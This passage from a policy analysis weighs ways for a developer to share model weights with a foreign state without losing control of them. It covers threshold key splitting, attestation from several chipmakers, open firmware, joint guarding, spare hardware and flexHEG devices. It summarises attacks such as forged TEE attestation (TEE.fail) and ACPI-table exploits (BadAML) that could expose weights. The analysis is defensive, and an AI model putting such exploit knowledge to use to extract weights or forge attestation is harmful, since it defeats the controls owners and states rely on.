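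Renewing a lease could require fewer approvals than releasing the key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes something similar for chip firmware. Every member of a group of "approvers", probably major states, would have to sign a change, but a majority or even one of them could extend the life of the existing version. State B's image could likewise accept a lease extension from any one of the five while the model is running, and require three shares only after a restart. This wouldn't weaken the protection of K, because an extension doesn't send the key anywhere, but it would make the model harder to withdraw, which the developer may not accept.

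Because shares can leak over the years, the holders can refresh them by adding a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, which changes every share but leaves K the same. A thief who stole two shares before a refresh and one after it cannot combine them to recover K. In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that refreshes shares automatically and expels members whose hardware becomes unsafe. They tested it on Intel's SGX and TDX and on Hygon's China Secure Virtualization, with up to 61 machines in one experiment. They cite the messaging service Signal, which already spreads shares of users' secrets across enclaves from different makers and across different clouds.

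Xu and colleagues rely on the makers' revocation notices to decide which members to expel. The five states could avoid even this reliance by keeping their shares in their own vaults instead of in enclaves. But they could at most agree to ignore a revocation; they couldn't sign firmware for a B200, certify a replacement GPU or lift an export ban.

The split also ends once the VM rebuilds K. The whole model is then in one server, where TEE.fail or a similar attack can reach it. Xu and colleagues also support multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate with shares of a secret and never rebuild it. They report an overhead of less than 18% over ordinary multi-party computation, but that is already slow, so the figure is no reason to expect a model with 400 billion parameters to run at a useful speed this way.

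### Requiring reports from more than one maker

The developer could require attestation reports from different makers' chips in the same server before releasing K. State B's server already produces an Intel report and an NVIDIA report, but TEE.fail showed that forging the Intel one is enough to defeat the check. Additional reports help only if something ties them all to one machine.

Data Center Execution Assurance, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe, combines the CPU's report with one from a separate security chip. Both chips record some of the same start-up measurements, and a verifier compares them. The verifier also challenges both chips at once and limits the time to answer, so a reply relayed from a distant machine would arrive late. A forger would need both chips' keys. If the server's operator isn't trusted, however, the scheme uses another Intel feature to check the hypervisor,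 so Intel keeps a central role.

Xu and colleagues argue that different designs have different flaws, and they assume that breaking each one takes a separate exploit. TEE.fail weakens that assumption, since the same kind of device worked against both Intel and AMD. A diversity of designs still had some value, because only the Intel attack produced forged reports.

Requiring approval from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA protects much less against governments than against thieves. If a thief had an independent 2% chance of stealing each company's signing key, he would have a 0.0008% chance of getting all three. But all three companies are American, and one government could order them all to cooperate as easily as it could order one. The requirement also lets any one of them stop the model. If each independently had a 2% chance per year of withdrawing its approval, the chance that at least one did so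 in a given year would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Accepting any one maker's approval would make a cut-off less likely but a forgery easier.

Chipmakers outside the United States could reduce this dependence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Huawei and the British firm Graphcore, like NVIDIA and Google, have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. The survey of 51 accelerator designs by Wang and colleagues includes many for Arm processors and four for RISC-V, an open processor standard that any country's firms may use. But the survey found that such designs aren't yet widely used, that 43 support only one type of accelerator, and that only 12 have published source code. State B could already use different makers' processors to guard the key shares, but it would still have to run the model on American GPUs.

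Aarne and Petrie suggest a design for two blocs that distrust each other. Each bloc makes its own security processor to the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A third country could trust the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. In theory, this is the best protection against a maker that forges reports. However, either bloc could presumably lock state B's server by making its own processor produce a different output.

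Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to verify AI computing without chips that both sides must trust. Devices on a data centre's cables record hashes of its traffic. Later, each side's own computers re-run a random sample of the work, and a verdict leaves the building only if the computers agree. Optical splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope, let each side see what the other's devices send.

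In that plan, the secrets stay in their owner's building and the rival brings in equipment to check. State B's arrangement instead puts the developer's secrets in the other party's building. A similar Oxford proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover undeclared computers, which are where state B would run a stolen copy.

### Opening the firmware and the chips

If a maker published its firmware's source code, outsiders could look for flaws and back doors. To check that the signed firmware matches that source, they would also need a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the file the maker signed. A public log could hold the hash of every signed version. State B's verifier would reject any firmware missing from the log, so a maker that signed a special version for state B would have to publish its hash. Browsers already use a log of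 this kind to catch false website certificates.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* grades openness by who reviews a system: the maker's own staff, outside experts with special access, or anybody. Each reviewer signs a certificate for a specific version, so others can hold them to account. An outside audit helps less if nobody can link it to the machine in use. For example, auditors reviewed the design of Amazon's Nitro system, but the audit gives no technical guarantee that the deployed machines match that design. People in the paper's survey of more than 800 non-experts were more willing to share data with more transparent systems, which is evidence about public trust but doesn't show that those systems were safer.

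Publishing one component isn't enough. When a VM starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs that the VM's operating system runs. In an attack called BadAML, researchers showed that such a program could read and change the VM's private memory, and Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. The Ritual employee argues in the essay that Google could therefore add a back door through these tables even if it published its firmware. In state B's building, state B supplies the tables. The developer's policy should check the tables' hashes, which Intel's standard VM firmware records when configured correctly.

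Open-source code also wouldn't protect state B from a cut-off, because state B could fix a flaw in it but couldn't sign the fix. To change that, NVIDIA would have to let owners add their own signing keys, but the developer would then worry about what state B might sign.

Chips are harder to check than code. Open designs for security chips exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but a finished chip may not match its design. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change by altering only the chemical impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Aarne and Petrie would put inspectors from each bloc in the factories, assign finished devices to customers at random, and take about one in every thousand apart. The chance of sampling at least one of n altered devices is

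1 − 0.999^n,

which is 63% if a maker alters 1,000 devices, but only 0.8% if it alters just the eight going to state B. Random assignment matters more here, because the maker wouldn't know which eight to alter.

The most ambitious projects aim to end the chip maker's control of the keys. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny variations in the silicon, so the factory never has to store it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also expect progress to require hardware of this type. The signing part alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study, so State B can't plan a purchase around these chips yet.

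### Guarding the site together

Round-the-clock guards from several states would be the most direct way to prevent copying. Visits alone would catch very little, because an inspector arriving at one random moment each week would have about a 0.15% chance of walking in during a 15-minute extraction. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest tamper-resistant cameras that show whether anyone touches the machines without revealing what the machines compute. Devices would also record when they lose power, and the owner would have to explain each gap. Attaching equipment to a memory module normally requires switching the server off, which would leave such a gap. Cankaya also proposes sensors for unusual radio signals and sound, and inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

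He argues that guarding against rivals who want to stay hidden is easier than it looks, because such a rival loses if it is caught even once. This argument holds for a treaty that both sides want to keep, but it works less well for weights, because a state that no longer cares about being caught needs to copy them only once and can keep the copy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the same institute as Cankaya's paper, suggests a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. A neutral country could host state B's server, with guards from A, B and the host. This would make the weights harder to copy, but state B would again depend on a foreign building and the cables leading to it.

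According to the Ritual employee's essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to, rather than accepting anyone with a valid report. State B should expect developers to want similar control over the site. Joint custody could provide that control without handing the building to state A.

### Buying spares in advance

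State B could buy a second eight-GPU server for spare parts. At the earlier illustrative failure rate of 5% per GPU per year, there is a 99.6% chance that at least eight of the 16 GPUs still work after five years, and about an 86% chance after ten. The model needs only four GPUs. Power supplies, boards and cooling parts also fail, so the stock should include them. Stocking spares is the cheapest protection against export bans and discontinued products, and state B can arrange it alone.

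A spare is useful only if the key service will accept it. When State B buys spare GPUs and CPUs, it should download their certificates, ask the developer to approve their identifiers, and test each machine with a real key release. Otherwise, a processor stored for six years with old firmware might fail its first check.

The developer may want the spare servers sealed, because State B's engineers could practise an attack on an unguarded one before trying it on the server in use. Aarne and Petrie would also send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would stop the host from opening them up at leisure. Seals would only slow State B down, because it could buy practice machines on the open market.

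Stockpiling spare processors doesn't help if a firm refuses to provide a key. The spares also become outdated at the same time, so a processor bought today will still be vulnerable to TEE.fail when it comes out of storage.

### Hardware designed for agreements between states

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed design for AI chips that states could rely on in an agreement. Each AI chip would come with a security chip, the "guarantee processor", which could prove what work the AI chip had done and refuse work that broke agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect both chips from tampering. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering options, which range from software and firmware changes to retrofitted parts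 and new chips.

Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement that comes close to satisfying both the developer and state B. A state could share a model with other states' devices so that nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The recipients could use the model in private, and nobody could withdraw it. Aarne and Petrie offer this as one way to stop an AI leader from upsetting the balance of power, but they call such guarantees radical and speculative. They add that it is hard to force a state to share a model without a trusted third party holding it in escrow.

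They also suggest ways to limit cut-offs. A chip could require a current operating licence but accept one from any of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. If only the US government could issue licences, its refusal alone would stop the chip. Chips could also permanently allow work that the states had once approved, such as running a particular model they had judged safe. State B would benefit greatly from that rule, though the authors warn that it may be difficult to build into early versions.

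Current products are far from what these plans require. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security designs to fall short because firms build them for lower stakes and rush them to market. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the series, lists technical difficulty among the proposal's limits. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

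Governments and companies have tested a narrower use, evaluating models in a shared enclave. To keep their material secret from each other, an outside tester loads its questions and a developer loads its weights into a protected machine that releases only the agreed results. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small pilot with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic on a cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100. The pilot used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test of a proprietary Google model, using unpublished questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking group.

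These trials show that a developer and a government body can agree on an enclave and use it. They don't test state B's situation, because an evaluation is temporary and losing access would only interrupt the evaluation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers secure evaluation nearly solved in theory for simple cases, but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. One of its reasons, that the H100's confidential mode worked with only a single GPU, is now outdated, but its objection about physical attacks has become stronger.

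States could also build the model together. Aarne and Petrie mention a single international project for frontier AI, whose members could run its models on protected chips at home. No member would be just a customer, and the project's voting rules would decide who could withdraw the key. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political ask. The members would also still have to buy GPUs.

### The remedies compared

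| Remedy | Cut-off | Copying of weights | False attestation | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier run by the host or a neutral body | Helps if a maker closes its service, not if the developer refuses | Slightly worse, because revocation data goes out of date | No help | Partly; the makers still supply the data |
| Key split among five states | Helps against refusal by one or two states, not against the makers | Stops one state from misusing K alone, not theft from the server | No help | The cryptography is; no states have agreed to use it |
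| Reports from several makers | Worse, because each maker can block | Helps only by making forgery harder | Helps against one stolen key or dishonest firm, not a government that controls them all | Partly |
| Open firmware, logs and audits | No help while only the maker can sign | Helps reviewers find flaws | Exposes firmware made for one victim, not altered chips | Partly for Intel and AMD |
| Open chip designs | Helps if several countries can make them | Depends on the design | Could remove the maker's copy of the signing key | No |
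| Joint guards and inspection | Mixed, because guards can cut the power | Strongest protection available | Stops the host from extracting the server's signing keys | Yes, if the states agree |
| Spare machines and parts | Helps against export bans and breakdowns, not a refused key | Slightly worse, because there are more chips to attack | No help | Yes |
| FlexHEG devices | Could make sharing permanent | Could help if the enclosure holds | Could help if rival states check the design | No |
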